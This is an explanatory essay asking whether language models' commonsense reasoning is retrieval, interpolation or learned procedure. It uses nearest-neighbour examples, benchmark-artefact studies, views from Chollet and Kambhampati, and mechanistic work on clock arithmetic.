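# Is commonsense reasoning in language models pattern-matching? What the nearest-neighbour comparison shows

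## What is in dispute, and the ideas needed to follow it

Commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions from facts about objects, people and causes that nearly everyone knows but rarely states. For example, is a glass that falls off a table more likely to break on a tiled floor or on a carpet? The answer depends on glass being brittle, tile being hard and carpet being soft, none of which the question mentions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions like this correctly, but researchers disagree about how they do it.

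One explanation for the answer "tile" is that the language model worked it out from a rough internal model of falling objects, which implies that a brittle thing tends to shatter on a hard surface. The other is that the question resembled something the language model had read. "Glass", "tile" and "breaks" appear together in many sentences, and the language model continues the question the way such sentences usually continue. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) uses the falling glass to contrast a structured "world model" with mere association. Both explanations predict "tile", so the right answer doesn't distinguish them. Questions unlike anything in the training text should, because a language model that computes the answer should still do well on them, while one that relies on resemblance should do worse.

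Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2022) distinguish several kinds of unstated facts in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*: physical common sense (a car is heavier than an apple), social common sense (people are happy to receive gifts) and temporal common sense (cooking an egg takes less time than baking a cake).

### Language models and representations

A language model is a program that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", it should give "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. To write text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and predicts again. It makes its predictions with a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights.

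Training sets the network's weights in four stages, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). In pretraining, the network predicts each next word in billions of words of text, and after each wrong prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word more probable. Developers then train it on instructions paired with responses, on pairs of responses in which one is preferable, and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or logic puzzles. The trained network keeps the weights but not the training text, although the weights can be enough to reproduce some passages word for word.

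A model can answer a question that never appeared in its training data in those exact words by drawing on related texts. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it can draw on other questions about authorship, such as who wrote *The Dream of the Red Chamber*, for the fact that a name comes next, and on the many texts about Darwin for which name to give. Both sides of the dispute can accept this account, but they disagree about what "drawing on" amounts to.

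Before a network can do anything with a word or a sentence, it turns it into a list of numbers, or vector. This list is the input's representation. One can think of it as a point in space, so that inputs lie near to or far from one another, and a similarity measure is the rule that says how near. The usual one is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $v$ and $w$:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v_1w_1 + v_2w_2 + \dots + v_Nw_N}{|v|\,|w|}$$

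Here $|v|$ is the length of $v$. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* gives a small example that counts how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a word in Wikipedia. The vector for "cherry" is (442, 8, 2), for "digital" (5, 1683, 1670), and for "information" (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and that of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018. In a modern network, the numbers are learned in training instead of counted, each vector has far more of them, and a word's vector changes with the sentence around it.

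### A nearest-neighbour method, worked by hand

The critics compare language models to a much older technique, the nearest-neighbour method, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges devised in 1951. It stores past cases along with their outcomes. Given a new case, it finds the $k$ most similar stored cases and copies their outcome, by majority vote if they disagree.

Suppose someone has recorded six falls and rated each from 0 to 10 for floor hardness and object fragility (the numbers are invented). The new case is a drinking glass falling on tile, with hardness 8 and fragility 8. The similarity measure is straight-line distance, so one of the recorded falls, a china cup at (10, 8), is $\sqrt{(10-8)^2 + (8-8)^2} = 2$ away.

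| Stored fall | Hardness | Fragility | Outcome | Distance from glass on tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam jar on tile | 8 | 7 | whole | 1.0 |
| China cup on concrete | 10 | 8 | broke | 2.0 |
| Wine glass on floorboards | 6 | 9 | broke | 2.2 |
| Wine glass on carpet | 2 | 9 | whole | 6.1 |
| Steel spoon on tile | 8 | 1 | whole | 7.0 |
| Rubber ball on carpet | 2 | 1 | whole | 9.2 |

With $k=1$, the method uses only the jam jar, which survived, so it predicts that the glass will survive. With $k=3$, it also uses the cup and the wine glass on floorboards. Both broke, and they outnumber the jar, so the method predicts that the glass will break.

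For a drinking glass on carpet, at (2, 8), the nearest case is the wine glass on carpet, so $k=1$ predicts that it stays whole. The next two are the wine glass on floorboards and the jam jar, so $k=3$ predicts the same outcome by two votes to one. The three-neighbour version therefore answers the opening question correctly. Because one jar happened to survive, the one-neighbour version predicts that the glass stays whole on both floors, so it cannot answer the question.

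Small changes to the rules can reverse the prediction. The tutorial *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) describes a common refinement that gives each neighbour a vote of one divided by its distance. The jar then has a vote of 1 and the two breakages have 0.50 and 0.45, so the method predicts that the glass on tile survives, by 1 to 0.95. If instead $k=1$ and each point of hardness counts for only a quarter as much, the cup moves to a distance of 0.5 and becomes the nearest neighbour, so the method predicts that the glass breaks.

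The stored cases were the same throughout, and only the treatment of nearness changed. This toy example also depended heavily on a person choosing hardness and fragility as the two axes in advance. If the axes had been the object's colour and the day of the week, no value of $k$ would have helped much. In a neural network, training makes this choice instead, and much of the dispute is about how much difference that makes.

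### Three things "pattern-matching" can mean

Critics often say that a language model is "just pattern-matching", meaning that it answers based on resemblance to earlier cases. This criticism covers at least three different claims.

*Retrieval* is reproducing an answer stored from one or a few training examples. For example, a model retrieves if it outputs "tile" because it was trained on a web page about glasses breaking on tile and surviving on carpet, and the question was similar enough to that page to trigger the stored answer. The nearest-neighbour method with $k=1$ is pure retrieval.

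*Interpolation* is blending the answers of neighbouring training examples. The training data doesn't need to include a page comparing the two floors. The new question falls among examples about cups on concrete, bottles on pavements and vases on rugs, and the model's answer is roughly an average of their answers. This is closer to a nearest-neighbour method with $k=3$.

A *learned procedure* is a sequence of steps that a model acquires from many examples and applies to new inputs. For the falling glass, the model might work out how brittle the object is and how hard the surface is, then predict a break if both are high. Such a model could handle an object that its training text never describes being dropped, if it could tell that the object was brittle. Calling this pattern-matching uses the term loosely, but not absurdly, because the model must still recognise which procedure fits the question.

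All three give the answer "tile". A pair of test items from Studdiford and Lupyan distinguishes them better. In the ordinary version, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. In the altered version, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, and the expected answer is that it gets colder. For the altered version, retrieving a remembered scene of soup and stoves gives "warmer". Interpolation does the same unless the representation places soup on tables far from soup on stoves. A procedure that tracks what the stove is heating gives "colder".

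### How the suspicion arose

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that was meant to be impossible to pass by relying on resemblance. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. In one version of the example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence; in the other, because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb changes whether "they" refers to the councilmen or the demonstrators, and the reader seems to need some knowledge of councils and protests to tell which. In the best-known item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or, in the second version, too small.

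The rules excluded sentences with easy clues. They ruled out a pair of sentences about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. They also ruled out a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so any clue outside the changed word would favour the right answer only half the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people score about 95%.

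Machines did badly at first, then improved suddenly. In the only formal competition, held in 2016, the best of six entries scored 58% on a set of 60 pronoun problems. In May 2019 a system built on a pretrained language model scored 72.5% on the standard collection of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several of the people behind the challenge, reviews how it was beaten. Some items were faulty. Trichelair and co-workers found that simple word associations solve 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%. For instance, when a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repairing, a system can pick the roof because "repair" goes with roofs and hardly ever with trees. But this flaw cannot account for much of the result, since a system that got all 37 right and guessed at random between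 the two answers for the rest would score about 57%. Elazar and co-workers pointed more broadly to lax scoring, clues that had survived attempts to remove them, and knowledge leaking in from huge training sets (whether the test items themselves had leaked is a separate and harder problem). When they corrected for these, scores dropped significantly.

Kocijan and colleagues also blamed their own premise that, because people use common sense to resolve such pronouns, a machine would have to use it as well. They thought the models had shown this premise to be false, and they saw little evidence that those models could reason consistently about everyday matters. The first claim seems right, because a correct answer does not reveal the method behind it. For the same reason, the models' success on the test does not show that they were retrieving or interpolating.

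Evidence of actual shortcuts came from other benchmarks. The simplest check is to hide part of each question and see whether the score falls. If it hardly does, the test contains artefacts, accidental regularities that give the answer away. One test asked which of two unstated assumptions linked a reason to a conclusion. BERT, an early language model, scored 77% on it, close to the 80% of untrained people, but Niven and Kao found that the mere presence of words such as "not" predicted the answer. When they added examples to cancel that signal, BERT's score fell to chance. In *Shortcutted Commonsense* (2021), Branco, Branco and colleagues retrained models on incomplete questions from four tests, including the cleaned version of this one. On the cleaned test and PIQA, the scores stayed close to those for complete questions. PIQA asks for the better of two ways to do a practical task, such as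 filtering water on a camping trip.

Li and co-workers, in a study they began circulating in 2021, ran a similar check on models with no special training for the tests ("zero-shot"). They had the model choose among the candidate answers without seeing the question at all. These are the results for Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, as Li and colleagues report them in the later version of the paper:

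| Test | Chance (%) | Answers only (%) | Question and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 50 | 73.2 | 80.5 |
| HellaSwag (how a story goes on) | 25 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| Social IQa (people's motives and feelings) | 33 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns, after Winograd) | 50 | 50.8 | 71.1 |

Gopher's scores with and without the question are close on PIQA, where it achieved about three quarters of its margin over chance without the question. On HellaSwag it achieved more than half of its margin that way. The other two tests show a different pattern. On WinoGrande, Gopher scored barely above chance without the question and 20 points higher with it, so the gain depended on something in the question. The finding is strong evidence against taking raw benchmark scores at face value, but much weaker evidence that the models made no use of the situations described to them.

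These scores are out of date. On the everyday questions that Studdiford and Lupyan asked people and models in 2026, people averaged 71%, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%.

### The positions and where they part

Higher scores have not settled the argument, because each side interprets them differently. The LessWrong post *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* takes the critics' position that networks compress their inputs into a simpler space and interpolate there between training examples, in a way "very similar to k-nearest neighbors", and so cannot find trends that reach beyond the examples. A comment on the post gives one of the two main answers, that interpolating in a space the network has learned need not limit it in any meaningful way. Studdiford and Lupyan give the other, that people also handle everyday questions largely by matching patterns, so the criticism does not distinguish models from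 people even where it is true. The dispute involves five questions. The first is what the mathematics of nearest-neighbour methods implies about neural networks. The second is whether the training examples most similar to a question are the ones that produce the answer. The third is what models do when someone alters a familiar problem so that its usual answer is wrong (should you walk or drive to a car wash round the corner?). The fourth is how well models do on problems absent from their training data. The fifth is whether any result could refute the claim that a solved problem resembled something in that data.

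## The case that models interpolate between training examples

When *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* appeared in January 2022, the best-known language model was GPT-3, and some researchers feared that simply making it larger would produce something dangerous. ("GPT-N" means any such larger successor.) The post's author thought this unlikely, because networks seemed able only to fill the gaps between their training examples. The argument has four steps:

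1. A network compresses its inputs onto a surface with far fewer dimensions than the inputs themselves.
2. On that surface it fits the answers piece by piece, joining neighbouring training examples with short straight segments.
3. Each piece depends only on the examples around it, so the fit holds near the training data and nowhere else.
4. Problems far from the training data are therefore out of reach, and a larger network of the same kind will not reach them either.

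*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) illustrates compression with FaceNet, a network that recognises people in photographs. Each photograph is a grid of 220 by 220 pixels in three colours, or 145,200 numbers, which FaceNet reduces to 128. Training moves photographs of the same person close together in this smaller space and keeps different people apart, so lighting and camera angle have little effect on where a photograph lies. FaceNet can then identify someone in a new photograph by finding whose photographs are nearest. A language model would do something similar if it placed questions about breakages close together, whatever objects they mentioned.

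GPT-3's mistakes made the rest of the argument plausible. Asked how many eyes a horse has, it answered four, the number of legs. It scored 35% on multiple-choice physics questions at about high-school level, where guessing gives 25%, although its training text probably contained the equations. The author concluded that GPT-3 had some common sense, but mainly the quick, gut-reaction kind. The post also cites a finding that large models, when generating text without a prompt, copy about 1% of it word for word from the training data. This is evidence that models retrieve text, which is different from interpolating, and it doesn't explain the other 99%.

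Some of the post's evidence relies on two different meanings of "interpolation". As a network grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises around the size at which the network can just fit every training example exactly, then falls again. Researchers call that size the interpolation threshold, and the author treats it as a sign that networks work by interpolating between examples. But "interpolation" in this term only means passing through all the training points. A network that had found the true rule behind error-free data would also pass through them all, so an exact fit doesn't show what the network does between or beyond those points.

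### Why more data does not reveal the parabola

The post uses the curve $y = x^2$ to show that such fits are local. It claims that a neural network "will never figure out" this trend, however many parameters or examples it has.

A little arithmetic shows why straight segments behave this way. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and join neighbours with straight lines. Between 2 and 3 the line is $y = 5x - 6$. At $x = 2.5$ it gives 6.5, close to the true value of 6.25. At $x = 10$ the same line gives 44, and the true value is 100. (A one-nearest-neighbour method does worse still, since it copies the answer at $x = 3$ and gives 9.)

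More generally, suppose the points are $h$ apart and the last one is at $x = b$. Halfway between two points, the error is $h^2/4$. At a distance $d$ past the last point, it is

$$(b+d)^2 - \left[b^2 + (2b-h)\,d\right] = d^2 + hd$$

The square brackets hold the value on the last straight line. For points that stop at 3, this gives:

| Gap between points | Error halfway between points | Error at x = 10 |
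|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 49.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 49.07 |

Using a hundred times as many points makes the error inside the range ten thousand times smaller, but the error at 10 barely changes because the $d^2$ part does not depend on the data.

The parabola comes from a drawing in Hasson and colleagues' paper that explains what textbooks mean by a good fit and a bad one. The network they trained had to learn a sine wave. It had about 180,600 adjustable weights and 10,000 training examples, all with $x$ between −5 and 5, and they tested it on new values from −15 to 15. It predicted as well as the true formula between −5 and 5, but poorly outside that range. They trained a second network to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, leaving out 3 and 4. It could continue waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

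So the illustration is fair to small networks that map one number to another, although "never" goes beyond what these experiments show. A network given $x^2$ as an input only has to fit a straight line. The illustration applies less clearly to language models. A current model that reads a few pairs of numbers can write "$y = x^2$" and then calculate the value at 10. A critic can reply that the model merely retrieved the formula, which is common in its training text. That may be true, but it is a different argument, because retrieving a formula is not the same as joining points with straight lines.

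The GPT-N author took the illustration from Hasson and colleagues but left out their conclusion, which is nearly the opposite. In a further experiment, they kept the sine wave between −5 and 5 but replaced it on either side with an arbitrary wiggle. They retrained the same network on 30,000 examples from the whole range, and it now predicted new points throughout, whereas the sine formula worked only in the middle. They think the world outside the laboratory is more like the wiggle. Few everyday regularities follow a neat formula, and a network can manage without one if its examples are wide-ranging and dense enough. In their view, the inability to extrapolate matters less as the range of examples widens.

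### Rules that training misses, and rules it finds

If networks only blend examples, they should have trouble learning exact rules. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* gives Conway's Game of Life as an example. The game runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon built a small network that could carry out this rule exactly with the right weights, and trained it on over a million random boards, but training did not find those weights. The smallest such network could not learn to predict even two steps ahead, and the extra size a network needed to learn the task grew quickly with the number of steps.

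Predicting two steps ahead is a good way to tell a rule from a table of remembered cases. A cell's next state depends on the cell and its eight neighbours, so a table of $2^9 = 512$ cases covers one step. Someone who knows the rule can predict two steps by applying it twice, but a table of two-step cases would have to cover every five-by-five patch of cells, which can take $2^{25}$, or about 33.6 million, forms.

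Springer and Kenyon's result supports the suspicion that training can miss a simple rule even when the network is large enough to represent it. It supports the claim that models are accurate only near their training data much more weakly, because their network never learned the rule exactly, rather than learning it for familiar boards and failing on unfamiliar ones. Larger networks also did better, which counts against the view that size will not help.

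The author allows one exception, "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns an exact rule late in training. Alethea Power and colleagues found it in small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after reaching a fixed limit. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data and did badly on the rest. Much later, their accuracy on the rest jumped to 100%. Blending the answers to neighbouring sums cannot easily explain this, because those answers can be far apart. On a 97-hour clock, for example, 48 + 48 makes 96 but 48 + 49 makes 0.

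The author argues that grokking should be rare because the rule must break down easily into the network's matrix multiplications, and training must pick it out from infinitely many other functions that fit the same data. (Division on a 97-hour clock was one of Power's main examples of grokking, but the author wrongly counts division as missing from the grokked rules and treats its absence as significant.) Commenters objected strongly to the argument about infinitely many functions. Infinitely many functions also fit the training data but fail badly on new data, and trained networks reliably avoid those, so something in training must favour simpler functions. One commenter credited regularisation, which includes the common practice of penalising large weights. The author admitted that this part of the post was sloppy.

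If even a few networks learn to follow exact rules, then neural networks don't have to fit data piecewise, and only experiments can show how often a given model does.

### Chollet on fetching a method and making one

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, has long been the most prominent proponent of the interpolation view. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Chollet called language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" and said they work by memorisation and interpolation.

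Chollet distinguished two abilities that are both called reasoning. A pupil who has learned to solve equations of the form $ax + b = c$ can recall the method (subtract $b$, divide by $a$) and find that $3x + 5 = 2$ gives $x = -1$. Another pupil, who knows only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide, might work out the method unaided. Chollet claimed that language models on their own can do the first but not the second. He added that they recall methods badly because they store them as curves fitted to examples. His evidence was that models trained on millions of addition problems still got only about 70% of new ones right.

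On this view, models do more than the word "memorisation" suggests. The method for solving $ax + b = c$ gives correct answers to endless equations that nobody has written down, so a model that has learned it has a procedure, even if an unreliable one, and not only stored answers. Chollet thought a model could blend neighbouring procedures to handle tasks slightly different from familiar ones, but he denied that it could put together a procedure it had never learned.

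He also allowed that a language model could adapt to new tasks as part of a larger system that searches through possible solutions. Models trained to write long chains of thought, the intermediate steps before an answer, soon provided a test of this. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's set of visual puzzles, in which the solver must infer each puzzle's rule from a few examples. Chollet credited o3 with an ability to adapt "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He went further in a January 2025 post, writing that a system that passes the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" and is more than "pure memorized skill", though the test reveals little about how intelligent it is (quoted in Willison, 2025).

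Chollet did change his view of some systems, but not of pretraining. In a talk later that year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) maintained that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". In another talk, reported by the news site The Decoder, he likened skill to using existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He attributed the progress to work done on each new task as it arrived. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) named the theme of the year as the "refinement loop", which keeps revising a program for one particular task.

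In March 2026 Chollet launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that come without instructions. Models did badly at first. In Fast Company's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he repeated his earlier explanation that models are "reliant on memorization and retrieval", and they had not encountered these games or any like them. He thought models had more knowledge than any person but "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time".

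Within six months OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all the games, provided it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed before publication, describes how the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, had expected models to keep needing more moves than people, and reported that this expectation was wrong. By November, models from three companies had scored above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

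Chollet found the progress twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for human-level AI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). A Hacker News commenter replying to intenex quoted him as adding that the new models would challenge views people had formed by using older ones. His own explanation from March looks like one of those views, but he was describing the models of that month and had predicted that models would master the games in only about a year, depending on how much developers targeted the test. If developers trained their models on very many similar games, the test games were no longer far from the training data. In March, Chollet had excluded that approach from what he called solving the games "the right way".

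### Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval"

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies automated planning, reached a similar position from a different kind of test. In a 2024 essay, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he described what models do as approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model rebuilds an answer word by word, so the result may match no stored text and may be wrong. This falls somewhere between retrieval and interpolation, and Kambhampati did not need to choose between them because he was arguing against the belief that models plan.

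His group asked models to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and GPT-4 solved about a third of the puzzles. When the researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words but kept each puzzle's logic, GPT-4 solved almost none. A program that plans from the rules would do equally well on both versions. For GPT-4, this is stronger evidence of interpolation than anything in the GPT-N post, because only the wording became less familiar and the method of solution stayed the same.

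Models trained to reason at length did much better. In late 2024, Kambhampati's group found that OpenAI's o1 solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles and about half of the disguised ones, which they acknowledged was a very large improvement. So o1 was not relying on familiar names alone, but its lower score on the disguised puzzles suggests that names still mattered.

In 2025 Kambhampati and his co-workers turned to the chain of thought, urging researchers to stop treating its intermediate steps as a record of thinking. They had trained small models to solve mazes, and the models trained on intermediate steps from a different maze did about as well as those trained on the correct steps. The experiment shows that intermediate steps can help a model without being a valid argument for its answer. It does not show how the model gets the answer, which could be by interpolation or by a learned procedure.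 Kambhampati's change of view is therefore narrower than Chollet's. He accepts that the newer models solve far more problems, but disputes the usual explanation.

### How far away is an unseen problem?

The conclusion that models cannot solve unseen problems rests on the fourth step of the argument, and that step needs an assumption which the other three do not supply. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the representation of a problem $x$, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the training examples, and $D$ for the distance between two representations. If fits hold only near the data, the model's answer is trustworthy when

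$$\min_i D\big(\varphi(x), \varphi(x_i)\big) \le r$$

for some distance $r$. A problem is unseen if it differs from every $x_i$. To get from there to failure, one has to assume that unseen problems lie further than $r$ from all the examples, and many of them plainly don't.

The nearest-neighbour method can use the six recorded falls from the earlier example, with their ratings for hardness and fragility, to predict what happens when a sea urchin shell falls on tile, although none of them involves a sea urchin. If the shell has a fragility of 9, its three nearest neighbours are the jar, cup and wine glass, as they were for the drinking glass, and the method correctly predicts that it breaks. If distance were measured by shared words, the shell would be much further from these examples. FaceNet also handles new cases, on a large scale, since it can match photographs of people who appear nowhere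 in its training data. Hasson and colleagues call the region that the examples span the "interpolation zone" and point out that it can contain infinitely many new cases.

A smaller gap in the argument is that the model's answer can still be right beyond the distance $r$, even though nothing guarantees it. For example, straight segments fitted to $y = 2x$ stay correct however far one extends them. Whether a trend is straight depends on the representation, and the main reply to the critics is that networks learn representations that make trends straight.

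To defend the conclusion, a critic has to specify which unseen problems are far from the training examples, preferably before anyone tests them. Chollet does this better than the GPT-N post, because he counts a problem as far away when it needs a new method of solution, even if its subject is familiar. A commenter on the post quoted the researcher Steve Byrnes's version, that GPT-type models cannot go more than a couple of steps of inference beyond the concepts that people often use in the training data. Both versions can be proved wrong, and a recent result challenges both. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, as the journalist John Pavlus recounts in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Pavlus still thinks the science of what such models are doing is far from settled.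 But either mathematicians had missed a solution that was only a short step from what people had already written, or the model went a long way beyond its training text.

The GPT-N post sometimes explains a model's success by loosening what counts as near the training data. GPT-2 wrote an impressive continuation of Allen Ginsberg's lines about Moloch, and the post suggests that the model was really interpolating among "Moloch and Moloch-like sentences". If "near" can cover whatever a model turns out to do well, the claim that models only work near their data no longer predicts anything.

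People have written so much about kitchens, weather, children and broken crockery that most questions about them should lie close to many training examples. A model that only interpolates should therefore answer most commonsense questions correctly, a consequence that supporters of the argument rarely mention. It should make mistakes when familiar objects appear in an arrangement that people seldom describe, such as a pan of soup on the table while someone turns on the stove.

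## The case that learned representations remove the supposed limit

Whether an unseen problem lies near the training data depends on the space in which one measures distance. One commenter on *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* used this point to challenge the claim that networks "just interpolate". The commenter argued that the claim is false for raw inputs, because no network sees nearly enough examples to fill the space of possible inputs. The commenter added that it may be true in some other space into which the network first projects its inputs, but that it then isn't clear that interpolating limits the network in any meaningful way, especially if the network has learned the projection, as networks seem to do.

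A rough count supports the first half of the dilemma. Suppose only ten words could sensibly come next at each point in a sentence. That allows $10^{20}$ sentences of twenty words. A training text of ten trillion words contains at most $10^{13}$ stretches of that length, or one in ten million of the possible sentences. Including sentences that differ from one of these by a single word raises the share to about one in 55,000. A model that needed a close word-for-word match would lack one for almost every new sentence.

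A stricter version of the claim is geometric. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) summarises a result by Balestriero and co-workers, who defined interpolation as falling inside the convex hull of the training examples. They showed that most test cases fall outside it, both in the raw inputs and in the networks' internal spaces.

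The cause is the number of dimensions. If 100 stored cases and one new case come from the same source, the new one falls between the lowest and the highest about 98% of the time on any single measurement. It must do so on every measurement to lie inside the hull, and with 1,000 independent measurements the chance of that is about two in a billion. By this narrow definition, networks hardly ever interpolate. But a critic can answer that the argument was about closeness to the training examples, and a point just outside the hull may still be very close to them.

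### Addition on a 12-hour clock

Adding hours on a 12-hour clock illustrates the second half of the dilemma. On this clock, 3 + 4 makes 7, and so does 9 + 10. Suppose a nearest-neighbour method has stored the sums of all 144 ordered pairs of hours except (3, 4), which it now has to add.

A common way to give a network a symbol is one-hot coding. Each hour becomes a list of twelve numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in that hour's place, and a pair of hours becomes a list of 24. In this code 3 is no nearer to 4 than to 9, because any two different hours are equally far apart. The other pairs lie at only two distances from (3, 4):

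| Stored pairs | How many | Distance from (3, 4) | How many have the right sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hour in one position, such as (3, 5) | 22 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Different hours in both positions, such as (5, 2) | 121 | 2 | 11 |

All 22 of the nearest neighbours have the wrong sum, since changing one hour always changes the total. If they vote, each of the eleven wrong answers gets two votes and the right answer gets none, so the method does worse than guessing even though its examples include all the other additions on the clock.

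If each pair is instead placed at the angle of its sum, with 30 degrees for each hour, (3, 4) lies at 90 + 120 = 210 degrees. So do (5, 2), at 150 + 60, and (9, 10), at 270 + 300 = 570, which is one full turn plus 210. The nearest neighbour of (3, 4) is now at distance zero and has the right answer. Twelve stored pairs, one for each possible sum, are enough for the method to get the other 132 right. If no stored pair adds up to 7, copying the nearest case gives 6 or 8, although averaging the directions of those two would give 7.

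Whether a sum requires extrapolation depends on the shape of the representation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the circle with a slide rule, which adds numbers by laying lengths end to end. On a slide rule, 9 + 10 lands at 19, beyond every hour on the clock, so the sum is an extrapolation. On the circle it lands on 7, where other pairs already are, so it repeats a stored case.

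Placing pairs by the angle of their sum already adds them, so looking up a neighbour afterwards is trivial. One can describe any perfect solver this way, by placing each problem at its own answer and then copying the nearest stored case. A critic therefore can't infer a limit from the fact that a network compares neighbours at the end. But in this example a person who already knew how to add chose the circle, so a defender can't credit networks with much until someone shows that training finds useful representations by itself.

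### The code that training found

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, showed this for addition. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The inputs were one-hot, so they didn't encode that 3 comes just before 4. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, the networks grokked the task, as Power's had, and reached nearly 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

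The researchers then took one network apart and worked out how it added two numbers $a$ and $b$:

1. It turns each number into a position on a circle, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and $k$ is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It combines the two positions using formulas from school trigonometry, such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
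3. For each possible answer $c$, it calculates $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right sum.
4. It does this for five values of $k$, adds up the scores and gives the answer with the highest total.

With only one value of $k$, some wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, so it helps to use several. The network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

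Experiments on the network support this description. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. Replacing the network's output scores with a suitably weighted version of the formula in step 3 also made its predictions a little better.

Step 2 does the addition. Step 3 somewhat resembles a nearest-neighbour comparison, but the network compares the sum with 113 possible answers, not with stored training pairs. This is a learned procedure, but the commenter's point would hold even if the network were interpolating, provided it did so in a good enough space.

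Early in training, though, the same network retrieved memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues divide its training into three phases. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circular mechanism alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers because training penalised large weights. Without such a penalty, it never moved beyond memorising. The network got every training pair right by retrieval and later by calculation, so its score on those pairs could not have shown which method it was using.

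Multiplication on a clock seemed messier. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it used nearly every frequency, which suggested a different and less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to their mathematical tool, which suits addition. The networks re-code each number as a power of some fixed number and add the exponents. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is $3^2$ (since 9 is 2 more than 7) and 6 is $3^3$. Their product is therefore $3^5$, which is 5 on that clock, as is 2 × 6 = 12. So a network that follows a short procedure can look like a tangle of fitted curves when examined in the wrong coordinates.

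These networks learned their codes, which affects how far theory about simpler systems applies to them. One idealisation treats very wide networks as if each neuron's behaviour stayed fixed during training. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* calls this idealisation a good first step, but not a full account of real networks.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the addition result as highly relevant to the debate about what language models can do. But the result doesn't show that a chatbot does anything similar when someone asks about soup. Clock arithmetic has an exact rule and a tiny set of inputs, yet *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews follow-up work in which different training settings led networks to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

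### New problems from familiar steps

A model can also reach a new answer through a series of familiar steps. In long addition, each column requires adding two digits and perhaps a carried 1, so there are only 200 cases. A machine that looks up each column in a table of these 200 answers can add any two twenty-digit numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever added. It retrieves the result for each column, but the full answer is not in the table. The machine builds that answer by following a rule for moving along the columns and carrying.

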